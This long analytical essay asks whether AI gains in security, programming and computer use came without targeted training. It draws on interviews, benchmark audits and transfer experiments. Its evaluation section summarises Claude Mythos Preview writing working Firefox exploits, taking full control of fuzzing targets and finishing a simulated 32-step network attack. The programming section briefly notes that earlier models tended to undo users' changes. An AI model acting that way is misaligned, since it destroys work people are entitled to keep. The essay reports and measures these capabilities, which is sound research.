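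Slow feedback also makes training harder. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*). In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the training program grades the finished solution and applies that score to every step that led to it, so the model learns nothing until it finishes. A value function would help by estimating partway through how well things are going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows right away that something went wrong. But Sutskever thinks a value function only speeds learning up, and that developers could get the same results without one. If so, present methods can still learn tasks with slow feedback, but they need more training to do it.

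Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of the argument. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, he told Patel he was 90% confident that AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel, or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Patel took this to mean that Amodei did not fully believe the models generalise, since people get better at tasks whether or not they are easy to verify.

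Amodei replied that he already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks that people can verify to tasks that they can't. He gave no measurements, and his company sells the models. But he also described how models could fall short. They would master every task that people can verify and apply many of those skills to other tasks, but they would manage those other tasks only in part. Gains in coding and security would appear whether models stop there or become fully general, so such gains are weak evidence for either outcome.

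Tasks with scarce or misleading feedback would provide better evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one such test in his newsletter. An agent receives a sample of unknown material, a program that simulates heat moving through it, and the results of one heating experiment, and can design four more experiments. It has to report the sample's thermal properties with margins of error and predict a measurement that it isn't allowed to make. Nobody tells the agent that the simulator may be wrong, for example because the real sample contains a glued joint. Clark reports that only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings when the simulator left out real physics.

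An agent can't succeed at this task by trying everything, and the most convenient check, agreement with the simulator, can mislead it. So some models can now exercise judgement without a dependable check. But the task is still digital and numerical, and a developer could easily turn it into a training environment.

### Why laboratories pay for so much practice

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that developers pay for environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

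He sees the same thing in robotics. With very little training, people can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so he thinks the hardware is mostly good enough. A system that learned as people do could use it too. Instead, developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that developers only need reinforcement learning to build an automated AI researcher, which will then find a better way for machines to learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that developers also train models to make PowerPoint slides, which an AI researcher doesn't need to do. The second reply is that teaching a model a skill once, during training, may be cheaper than having it learn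 the skill again for every user. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but says most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

The reply about cost is stronger than Patel acknowledges. Hospitals teach new surgeons their procedures even though a good surgeon could work many of them out, because mistakes made in the meantime could harm patients. Likewise, a developer's spending shows that it expects practice to improve the product, but not how well the model would have done without that practice.

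Amodei explains the spending differently. He told Patel that Anthropic builds environments to get models to generalise, not to cover every skill. Like Mechanize, he compared this with pretraining, but at an earlier stage. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, which helped little with other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern by a rough form of linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way. If he is right, practice should also improve performance on tasks outside the practised set, whereas Patel's view implies that the gains should mostly stay within it.

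SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months its gains came only from later training, when developers choose which tasks to train a model on. This suggests that the gains depend heavily on that choice.

A model that does very well on hard tests may, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then apologise and bring back the first when the user points this out. Sutskever thinks this comes from how researchers choose what to train models on. He suspects that they look at the tests on which they want the next model to do well and design training to match. If models also "generalize dramatically worse than people", as he told Patel, their scores will rise much faster than their usefulness.

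He illustrated this with two students of competitive programming. The first wants to be the best, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises the techniques. The second finds the subject interesting, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel said the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations to train them on.

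Both students do well in contests, but the second practiced very little, so that student's result is better evidence of what else they could learn. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes experience into account. If Sutskever is right, we can infer little from OpenAI's programming olympiad results about how its models would do in an ordinary software job, let alone outside programming.

Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever said only that such people have "it" and that he had known one at university. The second student must also have spent years learning other things, and pretraining might play a similar role for a model. Patel suggested a possibility less flattering to models, that pretraining may already include the 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever said it is very hard to tell how models rely on pretraining data, and that he knows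 of no human equivalent to pretraining.

Sutskever offered no measurements to support his analogy of the two students. Amodei could say that current models resemble a third student, who practised thousands of different subjects for 10,000 hours in total. But the analogy does imply that heavily practised skills shouldn't transfer far to other subjects. If Mythos Preview became good at security without being trained on it, that is some evidence against Sutskever's view. The strength of that evidence depends on whether security is a different subject from programming.

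Sutskever also thinks more pretraining made models better at nearly everything, more or less uniformly, while reinforcement learning improves them more selectively. In his view, the broad gains from pretraining encouraged people to expect AGI from it. If he is right, an unexpected gain from more pretraining would be better evidence of growing general ability than the same gain after reinforcement learning on chosen tasks.

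### Learning on the job and from little data

Other sceptics argue that models lack abilities any general intelligence would have. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a model asked to use a software library released after its training ended. With documentation and enough help, it may eventually succeed. But its parameters don't change, so the next user has to give it the same help.

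Patel has met this problem in his own work, where he has tried for years to have models do tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. They might do the job at seven out of ten, he told Amodei, but he can't help them improve over time as he could an employee. His essay describes a dinner at which a biologist told him that her work had recently involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher there said that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses what makes people useful. He argues that another laboratory will prepare its slides differently, and that every job includes so many small tasks like this, changing from day to day, that nobody can build a training program for each.

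The other missing ability is learning from little data. Sutskever repeats the AI researcher Yann LeCun's example of a teenager learning to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain part of this, because it gave people excellent vision. Sutskever remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But he doesn't think evolution explains how people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Since people learn these reliably too, he concludes that they probably have a better general method of learning, not just useful knowledge from birth.

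Bach sets a higher standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than people, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. Most people would fail this test, and a model could fail it and still be AGI under most definitions, including those based on work or on human percentiles.

Some of these objections are about what current models can do, and others are about the method used to train them. The objection that models can't retain what they learned last week could become outdated with a new model. High scores don't refute the claim that no model trained this way will ever learn as people do, because that claim is about the method. Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is about what the model can do. Bach's objection is mostly about the method, since it concerns how much the system read in training.

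Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also objects to how developers now train neural networks, though not to the networks themselves. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating what it knows. They have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones, but Sutton calls it "totally curable".

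Marcus objects to the method because he thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while language models rely on a single mechanism for predicting sequences. Sutskever told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do. He sees people as proof that a better way of learning is possible.

Gains without specific training are evidence against the objection that the method can only produce skills developers deliberately train, but they have no bearing on whether models can retain what they learn after release.

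Amodei's main reply is that models may not need to learn on the job, because they start with much broader knowledge than any person and can learn within their context, the text they take into account at one time. A context of a million tokens holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks. He said that users of Anthropic's coding tool rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company long enough. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory of the project. Amodei took this as support for his view, arguing that if reading the code replaces six months of experience, then learning in context is enough wherever the knowledge is written down.

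Amodei and Patel disagree about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge is available in writing. Code records most of what a program does, but a warehouse manager may know which suppliers' promises to believe without ever having written it down or put it into words. Longer contexts won't help unless the model can also collect such knowledge by watching and asking, which Amodei expects future models to do. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. Patel expects early versions soon but thinks human-level learning of this kind may take another five to ten years.

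Even if models can't learn on the job, that is a barrier to AGI only under some definitions. OpenAI's charter definition, for example, doesn't require such learning. Sutskever points out that if AGI means a system that can already do everything, a person isn't one, because people lack most knowledge and rely on continual learning. He would rather aim for a mind like a very bright 15-year-old's, which could learn any job.

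### General abilities without a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of the case for generality than other sceptics. Their AI Snake Oil essay followed the release of OpenAI's o3, which had learned through reinforcement learning to search the web and use tools while reasoning. They describe o3 as a generalist agent that does a decent job of tasks such as comparing products, where a shopper learns from reviews which features matter and then adjusts the search. They also think a more competent system of the same design could plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. For example, language models are mediocre chess players at best, but such a system would be superhuman at chess because it could download and run a chess engine.

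Narayanan and Kapoor argue that meeting such a definition would not matter much. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded and whose effects were immediate. With AGI, they think, no level of ability has special significance, and the economic effects will depend on decades of slow adoption. In their view, capabilities can be general, but people have to make them useful largely one domain at a time. This would explain why people disagree about whether a model is close to AGI, since they are thinking of different domains and the gap between ability and usefulness varies by domain.

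Narayanan and Kapoor also find a problem with each common way of defining AGI. Definitions based on economic impact depend on the world as much as on the system, since a model can't outperform medical researchers if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on humanlike internal processes are hard to test. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that do well on the benchmarks but aren't useful elsewhere. A gain without specific training avoids part of this last problem, because developers weren't aiming at that skill. But it would still be a gain in ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that such gains occur.

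*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, rejects the idea that AI advances along a single line toward the human level and beyond. It calls AI "strange" because a system can have superhuman ability and still make errors that few people would make, even within one domain. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, rather than as a single underlying capacity. On this view, a gain in security skills would widen the range of things a system can do without making it generally smarter.

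*AI is not normal technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's broader position that AI resembles earlier technologies, arguing that gradual effects don't show that a technology is continuous with what came before. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points to an interview in which Narayanan foresees systems that chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to. The post argues that such a system, whatever its makers called it, would be AGI or very close to it.

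Another, simpler reply is that progress toward AGI is different from its arrival. A fifteen-year-old is closer to adulthood than a five-year-old, even though nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult. Someone who denies progress would have to make the stronger claim that general ability can't be measured on any scale.

### How sceptical predictions have fared

Some sceptical evidence is already out of date. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* relied partly on weak results on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, puzzle tests that people find easy. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on both, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. This removes one reason for the forecast, though it may still come true. Alberto wrote that there would be no AGI until models had mastered every version of the test, and pointed to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and people reliably score above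 90%. Two months later, OpenAI reported a near-perfect score for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, recorded a much lower one with its standard harness.

A reader of Alberto's post replied that such tests can only refute a claim of human-level intelligence, and that even a perfect score would prove nothing if developers had trained on similar games. That is reasonable, but anyone who took the low scores as a sign of a lasting barrier, rather than a current weakness, has to accept the high scores as evidence against such a barrier.

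Marcus argued in October 2025 that the gains from scale had begun to fade, citing the lukewarm reception of Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 did disappoint many users, as he had predicted. But a general slowdown is hard to reconcile with what models have done since, including the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. His narrower point about pretraining is harder to judge, because developers scaled up reinforcement learning at the same time.

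AI agents have also improved at using computers, where they had been weak. In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. Amodei recalled that by February 2026, scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in little more than a year. He still thought that computer use was too unreliable and that this was holding back deployment.

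Patel defends sceptics who change their standards. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he writes, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his old standard had left something out. Unlike the sceptics Chen and colleagues complain about, he says in advance that he would be satisfied by a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects that by 2030 models will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars and will have made significant progress in continual learning, but will not have automated all knowledge work.

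Other sceptical claims have held up better. Brockman himself said in spring 2026 that models still struggled with some very basic tasks that people can do. Kapoor, Narayanan and others report that reliability has also improved more slowly than accuracy, and they want developers to measure the two separately (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

Claims about long, independent work are harder to settle. In May 2026 Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues, writing in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept this as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But the prompt ran to thousands of lines, and Google published neither the code nor the logs. Simple operating systems are a common student project with many examples online,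 and Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied one, so it is unclear how much of the work was new.

In November 2025, Kapoor et al. wrote in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* that existing benchmarks would probably saturate while AI remained a mostly normal, tool-like technology, at least until some stronger form of AGI arrived. High scores on those benchmarks therefore fit their view. They would find it harder to explain a model that became reliable, without preparation, at work that no benchmark covers.

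## Whether the gains came without specific training

The argument that unexpected gains show progress toward AGI assumes that developers did not train models specifically for the skills that improved. Anthropic has said explicitly that it did not train its models specifically for computer security. For programming and web navigation, most of the public evidence suggests that developers did train models specifically for these skills.

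### Anthropic's statement

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They said the capabilities resulted from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

The statement covers only some security skills. "These capabilities" refers to test results that mostly concern turning software weaknesses into working attacks, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out training that taught the same skills indirectly. In the next sentence, Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements made the model better at both attacking weak code and repairing it. The statement could be true even if Anthropic had the model practise repairing thousands of insecure programs.

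Some retellings omitted these limits. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* states flatly that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. That would rule out practice at repairing insecure code, which Anthropic never said it had left out. Anthropic's sentence best fits the meaning of "without specific training" that concerns what developers intended.

Anthropic has published little that would help settle whether its models' gains came without specific training. Its *System Card* (2026) describes "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, meant to make the model an assistant that behaves according to the company's stated values. It doesn't list the tasks the model was trained on.

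### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of it. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at writing exploits, which is how Anthropic had described its previous best model, Opus 4.6, a month before the announcement.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a set of vulnerabilities that the model had found in the Firefox browser. It wrote two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

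In the formal version of the test, as Anthropic describes it, the model receives 50 groups of crashes and makes five attempts from each, 250 in all. It has to choose a promising crash and develop it into an exploit, working against a copy of the browser's code that lacks some of the usual defences. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs. The 181 exploits therefore show that the model could reliably recognise and use the best bugs, but not that it had found 181 different ones. After Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it exploited four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

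A second test used about a thousand open-source projects from a public fuzzing programme. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The models made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash on a five-level scale, from an ordinary crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets, all of which had the latest security fixes.

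The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of its expert-level challenges, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

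| Test | Run by | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | Carlini and colleagues | 2 | 181 |
| Fuzzing targets under full control | Carlini and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Known bugs reproduced from a description, out of 1,507 | Anthropic | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | AISI | 16 | 22 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | AISI | 0 | 3 |

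The gain looks enormous when a test counts only complete successes and moderate when it gives credit for partial ones. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned about this effect of scoring. AISI's simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. On a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the office network and never finished.

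### Unknown bugs and familiar kinds of bug

When a model solves a published security problem, it may be reproducing the published answer from memory. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system. In a few cases, it referred to walkthroughs that other people had published.

For this reason, the researchers concentrated on vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. They put the model in an isolated container with a program's source code and asked it, in effect, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report. It found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, and one in the video software FFmpeg that years of fuzzing and human review had missed. The search that found the OpenBSD bug took about a thousand runs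 and cost under $20,000.

The model could not have memorised these bugs, because no description of them existed, but it could have learned from thousands of similar ones. Programmers have been publishing vulnerability reports, repairs and explanations for decades, and training data drawn from the public internet includes many of them.

Carlini and colleagues largely accept this. They credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and say that Mythos Preview's exploits combined well-known techniques, even if the particular bugs and combinations were new. They add that most human experts also reuse known techniques. That is a good defence of the model's skill, but it also means that Mythos Preview relied on data about security to acquire it. Its improvement could count as untrained only in the sense that Anthropic didn't make it practise.

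Contamination can't explain how a model finds previously unknown bugs. Specific training still might, because a model trained for months on old vulnerabilities could find new ones too.

### How unusual the improvement was

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treating finding vulnerabilities separately from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

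Some comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 found little difference between them. Epoch AI explains that several of these comparisons used an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, and that both models scored near the maximum on many of the older tests. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger, and it later completed AISI's industrial simulation in three of ten attempts.

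The evidence about finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But people were also searching much harder, because Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for this work through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The security company AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the bugs Anthropic presented. In curl, which is heavily checked networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before.

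Epoch AI measured the size of the gain but not its cause. Still, a gain concentrated in exploits fits Anthropic's explanation quite well. An exploit usually takes a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin it. If an exploit takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will succeed in about 12% of attempts. If the model makes fewer mistakes in general and gets each step right 98% of the time, it will succeed in about 67%. A modest general improvement could produce a jump like the one on Firefox, even if nobody had trained the model to write exploits.

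Direct practice at writing exploits could produce the same jump, of course. A sudden improvement is weak evidence for either explanation.

### The suspicion of direct training

Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, argues that Anthropic probably did train the model on cyberattacks. Beren calls the idea highly speculative and claims no inside information, but considers security almost ideal for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because there is endless software to attack and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic had also been testing its models' security skills for safety reasons, so it already had tests that it could turn into training environments.

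Beren also notes that Mythos Preview improved hugely in security, substantially in programming and less in most other areas. Beren expects broad but modest gains from more pretraining, and thinks a sharp gain in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill.

This account would explain why security improved more than other subjects. But Beren writes that Anthropic had not explicitly stated where the skills came from, and doesn't discuss the sentence in which Carlini and colleagues had explained this four days earlier. If Anthropic had made attacks a regular part of training, that sentence would be seriously misleading. The model's large improvement in programming could also explain the pattern without direct training, since security depends heavily on programming.

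Another explanation is the model's size. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks Mythos Preview fits the earlier trend after accounting for the time that had passed and for developers being able to build larger models again. If size explains the gain, then on Sutskever's view of pretraining, the gain is better evidence of growing general ability. But Anthropic hasn't published enough to show whether size or practice was responsible.

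Even if Beren is right, some transfer took place. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to carry out attacks only if some of its attempts succeed and can be rewarded. Beren thinks Anthropic's models could begin to practise attacks because they had already learned software engineering.

### Before and after direct training at OpenAI

A rough comparison comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (December 2025), which reported sharp jumps on one of the company's main security tests with three models, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. Like Anthropic, OpenAI attributed such jumps to general progress, which it had seen "translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity".

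Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the new model "the first we’ve directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", which implies that OpenAI had not directly trained the three earlier models to do this. Two competing companies have therefore reported large gains in security from models that they say they did not directly train for it. But all three of the earlier OpenAI models belonged to a line specially optimised for programming, so their skill in security probably came from programming, a closely related skill.

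If direct training usually produces a dramatic spike, GPT-5.3-Codex should have shown one in finding vulnerabilities. The results were mixed:

- On CVE-Bench, in which a model has to find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, the score rose from 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 90%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).
- On the professional-level hacking challenges, the system card reports no material change, while OpenAI's launch page gives a rise from 67.4% to 77.6%.
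- In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor.
- Irregular, an outside security laboratory, measured 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, slightly below the 75% of GPT-5.2-Codex, but 86% on simulated network attacks, up from 68%.

The clearest gains were in long operations with many steps, rather than in the skill that OpenAI said it had trained. This is evidence against the idea that any large gain must come from direct training. The evidence is weak because OpenAI doesn't say how much of this training it did, the CVE-Bench score had little room to rise, and Irregular ran at least one of the older models in a different harness. Another company's results also can't show what Anthropic did.

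### Anthropic's later models

About a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a less powerful model, Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company's explanation of the model's weaker security skills: "During its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities." The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model improved greatly at programming while Anthropic deliberately held back its security skills. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's documentation as showing that those skills are similar to Opus 4.6's.

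This fits poorly with a simple version of Anthropic's earlier account, in which skill at security follows automatically from skill at programming, because the two should then have risen together. But Anthropic presumably tried to reduce the model's security skill because it expected that skill to rise otherwise, which fits its account well. The scores can't show how much the experiment achieved, because the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* calls the model less broadly capable than Mythos Preview, so it might have been weaker at security anyway.

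The experiment does show that by April 2026 Anthropic was considering security skills when it made training decisions, at least to limit them. That makes it harder to say that its later models gained such skills "without specific training". Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, was modestly better at security than Mythos Preview. Anthropic again gave only the broad categories of its training data, and *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary, lists both the data and the training methods as undisclosed.

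In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5, another of its recent models, on almost all its security tests. The comparison could help show whether the gains came without specific training if Anthropic explained how the two models' training differed. Without that explanation, the gap could come from a difference in size, from training on security tasks, or from a deliberate effort to limit Opus 5's security abilities.

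### Programming

Gains in programming don't meet the premise of no specific training, because developers openly train models to program. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 "further optimized for agentic coding", meaning programming where the model works through many steps by itself.

The training can be very specific. While training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting changes to the same files, and rewarded the model if it didn't undo them. Earlier models had tended to destroy users' work in this situation. The model was therefore trained to leave a colleague's changes alone, though this may look like considerateness it developed on its own.

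Better programming can lead to gains in other areas, and a model can generalise within programming to projects it has never seen. But a higher programming score is not itself a gain made without specific training, even if the test is perfect.

The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, uses automatic tests to check each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found two faults in it. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes scores too high. Some of the automatic tests also reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had this second fault.

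Together the faults make high scores particularly hard to interpret. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, about 16%, have faulty tests. A model that solves one of them may have happened to write its solution the way the test expects, or may have remembered the expected solution. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore partly reflect a better memory of the answers.

Contamination is also different from specific training. A model that has seen a test problem may reproduce the answer without being any better at programming. Training on a million other programming problems does make it better, but that improvement doesn't show transfer from another subject. Removing leaked problems from a test corrects only for memorised answers, so the remaining gains may still come from specific training.

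By the time of the audit, OpenAI was already reporting results on SWE-Bench Pro, which covers four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, and its predecessor scored 56.4%. OpenAI called the test "more contamination‑resistant", but a test can still grade solutions badly even if its answers are kept out of training data.

### Web navigation

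Developers also train models directly to use websites and other software. Beren writes that they rapidly built up training environments for web browsing and programming over the year or so before Mythos Preview. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments for all kinds of tasks. It may not have spent that much, but the figure suggests that companies expect much of the improvement to come from practice.

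After such practice, success on an unfamiliar website is not developer-aware generalisation, because the developers prepared the model for that kind of task. A gain would count as untrained only if the model's skill extended to a kind of software that none of the environments resembled. Buyers and sellers rarely publish what the environments contain, so it is hard to know which kinds of software would qualify.

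Scores on OSWorld, the computer-use test that Amodei cited, have risen quickly. On OSWorld-Verified, in which the model works by looking at the screen, people score about 72%. OpenAI reports scores of 38.2% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which appeared seven weeks later. The company presents the rise as part of a step toward "a single, general-purpose agent".

Improvement in programming doesn't obviously explain this, because the score on SWE-Bench Pro hardly changed between the two models. But the score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through typed commands, rose from 64.0% to 77.3%, so some broader skill at operating computers may have improved. OpenAI doesn't say how much the new model was trained on desktop tasks.

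Better vision can raise scores too. Opus 4.7 accepts images at a higher resolution than earlier models, and The Decoder reports significant gains in visual navigation. A model that can read a small label will click the right button more often, even if it is no better at planning a task or noticing a mistake. So a gain on a test like OSWorld can come from specific training, better vision or more general skills, and the total score doesn't show how much each contributed.

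### What outsiders can and can't check

Security offers the best evidence for gains without specific training, because it is the only one of the three domains in which a developer has denied training a model for the skill that improved. OpenAI's earlier models provide a second case. But the model's training data included a great deal about security, and security is close to programming, which both companies train for heavily. If the companies' accounts are true, the gains show that training in ordinary programming can make a model much better at attacking programs, but not that it can make a model better at subjects that have little to do with code.

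Outsiders can check much of what Anthropic said about the model's abilities. AISI ran its own tests, and software maintainers can confirm the bugs in their programs. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired when Anthropic announced the model, so Carlini and colleagues could not publish the details. Instead, they published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the documents containing those details. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against the published fingerprint to confirm that the company had it in April.

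Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the model practised finding or repairing vulnerabilities during training, how often, or what it was rewarded for. The model's overall improvement was unusually large, and Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers. But it calls the details "research-sensitive" and says this is the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly. It gave some outside reviewers more detail, but their task was to judge whether AI had sped up the company's research, not whether the model had trained on security.

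## Whether training in one domain improves others

Researchers can get around the developers' secrecy by training open models themselves and leaving whole domains out. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

In most of these experiments, researchers train several copies of one base model, each on a different domain, and test every copy on every domain. They put the results in a table with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal cells show how much training in a domain improved performance in that domain. The off-diagonal cells show transfer, the effect of training in one domain on performance in another.

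Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, each on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The copy trained on logic gained 24.2 percentage points on MATH500, a mathematics test, almost as much as the 25.7 gained by the copy trained on mathematics. Transfer from mathematics to logic was much weaker. The mathematics copy gained 9 points on the logic test, compared with 77 for the logic copy.

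### Some domains gain from almost any training

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, all four copies of the model gained at least 18 points on MATH500, a mathematics test, whatever they had practised. But on the puzzle test, the copy that practised puzzles gained 27 points and none of the others gained as many as four.

A larger experiment found a similar split. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, using 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Mathematics, code and science gained from training in other domains. Logic, simulation and questions about tables barely improved unless the model had practised them. Simulation here means predicting what a short program will output, or what input it received, without running it. It gained little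 even from training on code, although it sounds like part of programming.

Training in other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests much more than on harder ones.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues also trained a model on all six domains and compared it with three models that other groups had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base, mainly on mathematics or science problems. One test was the zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and what each person owns. Their model, which had practised such puzzles, scored 39%. The other three were good at mathematics but scored 1% or less. This suggests that practice at mathematics does not teach deduction in general.

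### From mathematics and code to medicine and law

The claim about AGI depends on transfer to work that has little to do with mathematics or code. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for this transfer in two ways, and the results support rather different conclusions.

One study compared 18 published models with the models they were built from, using 16 benchmarks. On average, models trained on code gained 9.49 points on code and 15.44 on mathematics. Models trained on mathematics, code or both lost an average of 0.27 points on knowledge-intensive tasks, which covered medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables.

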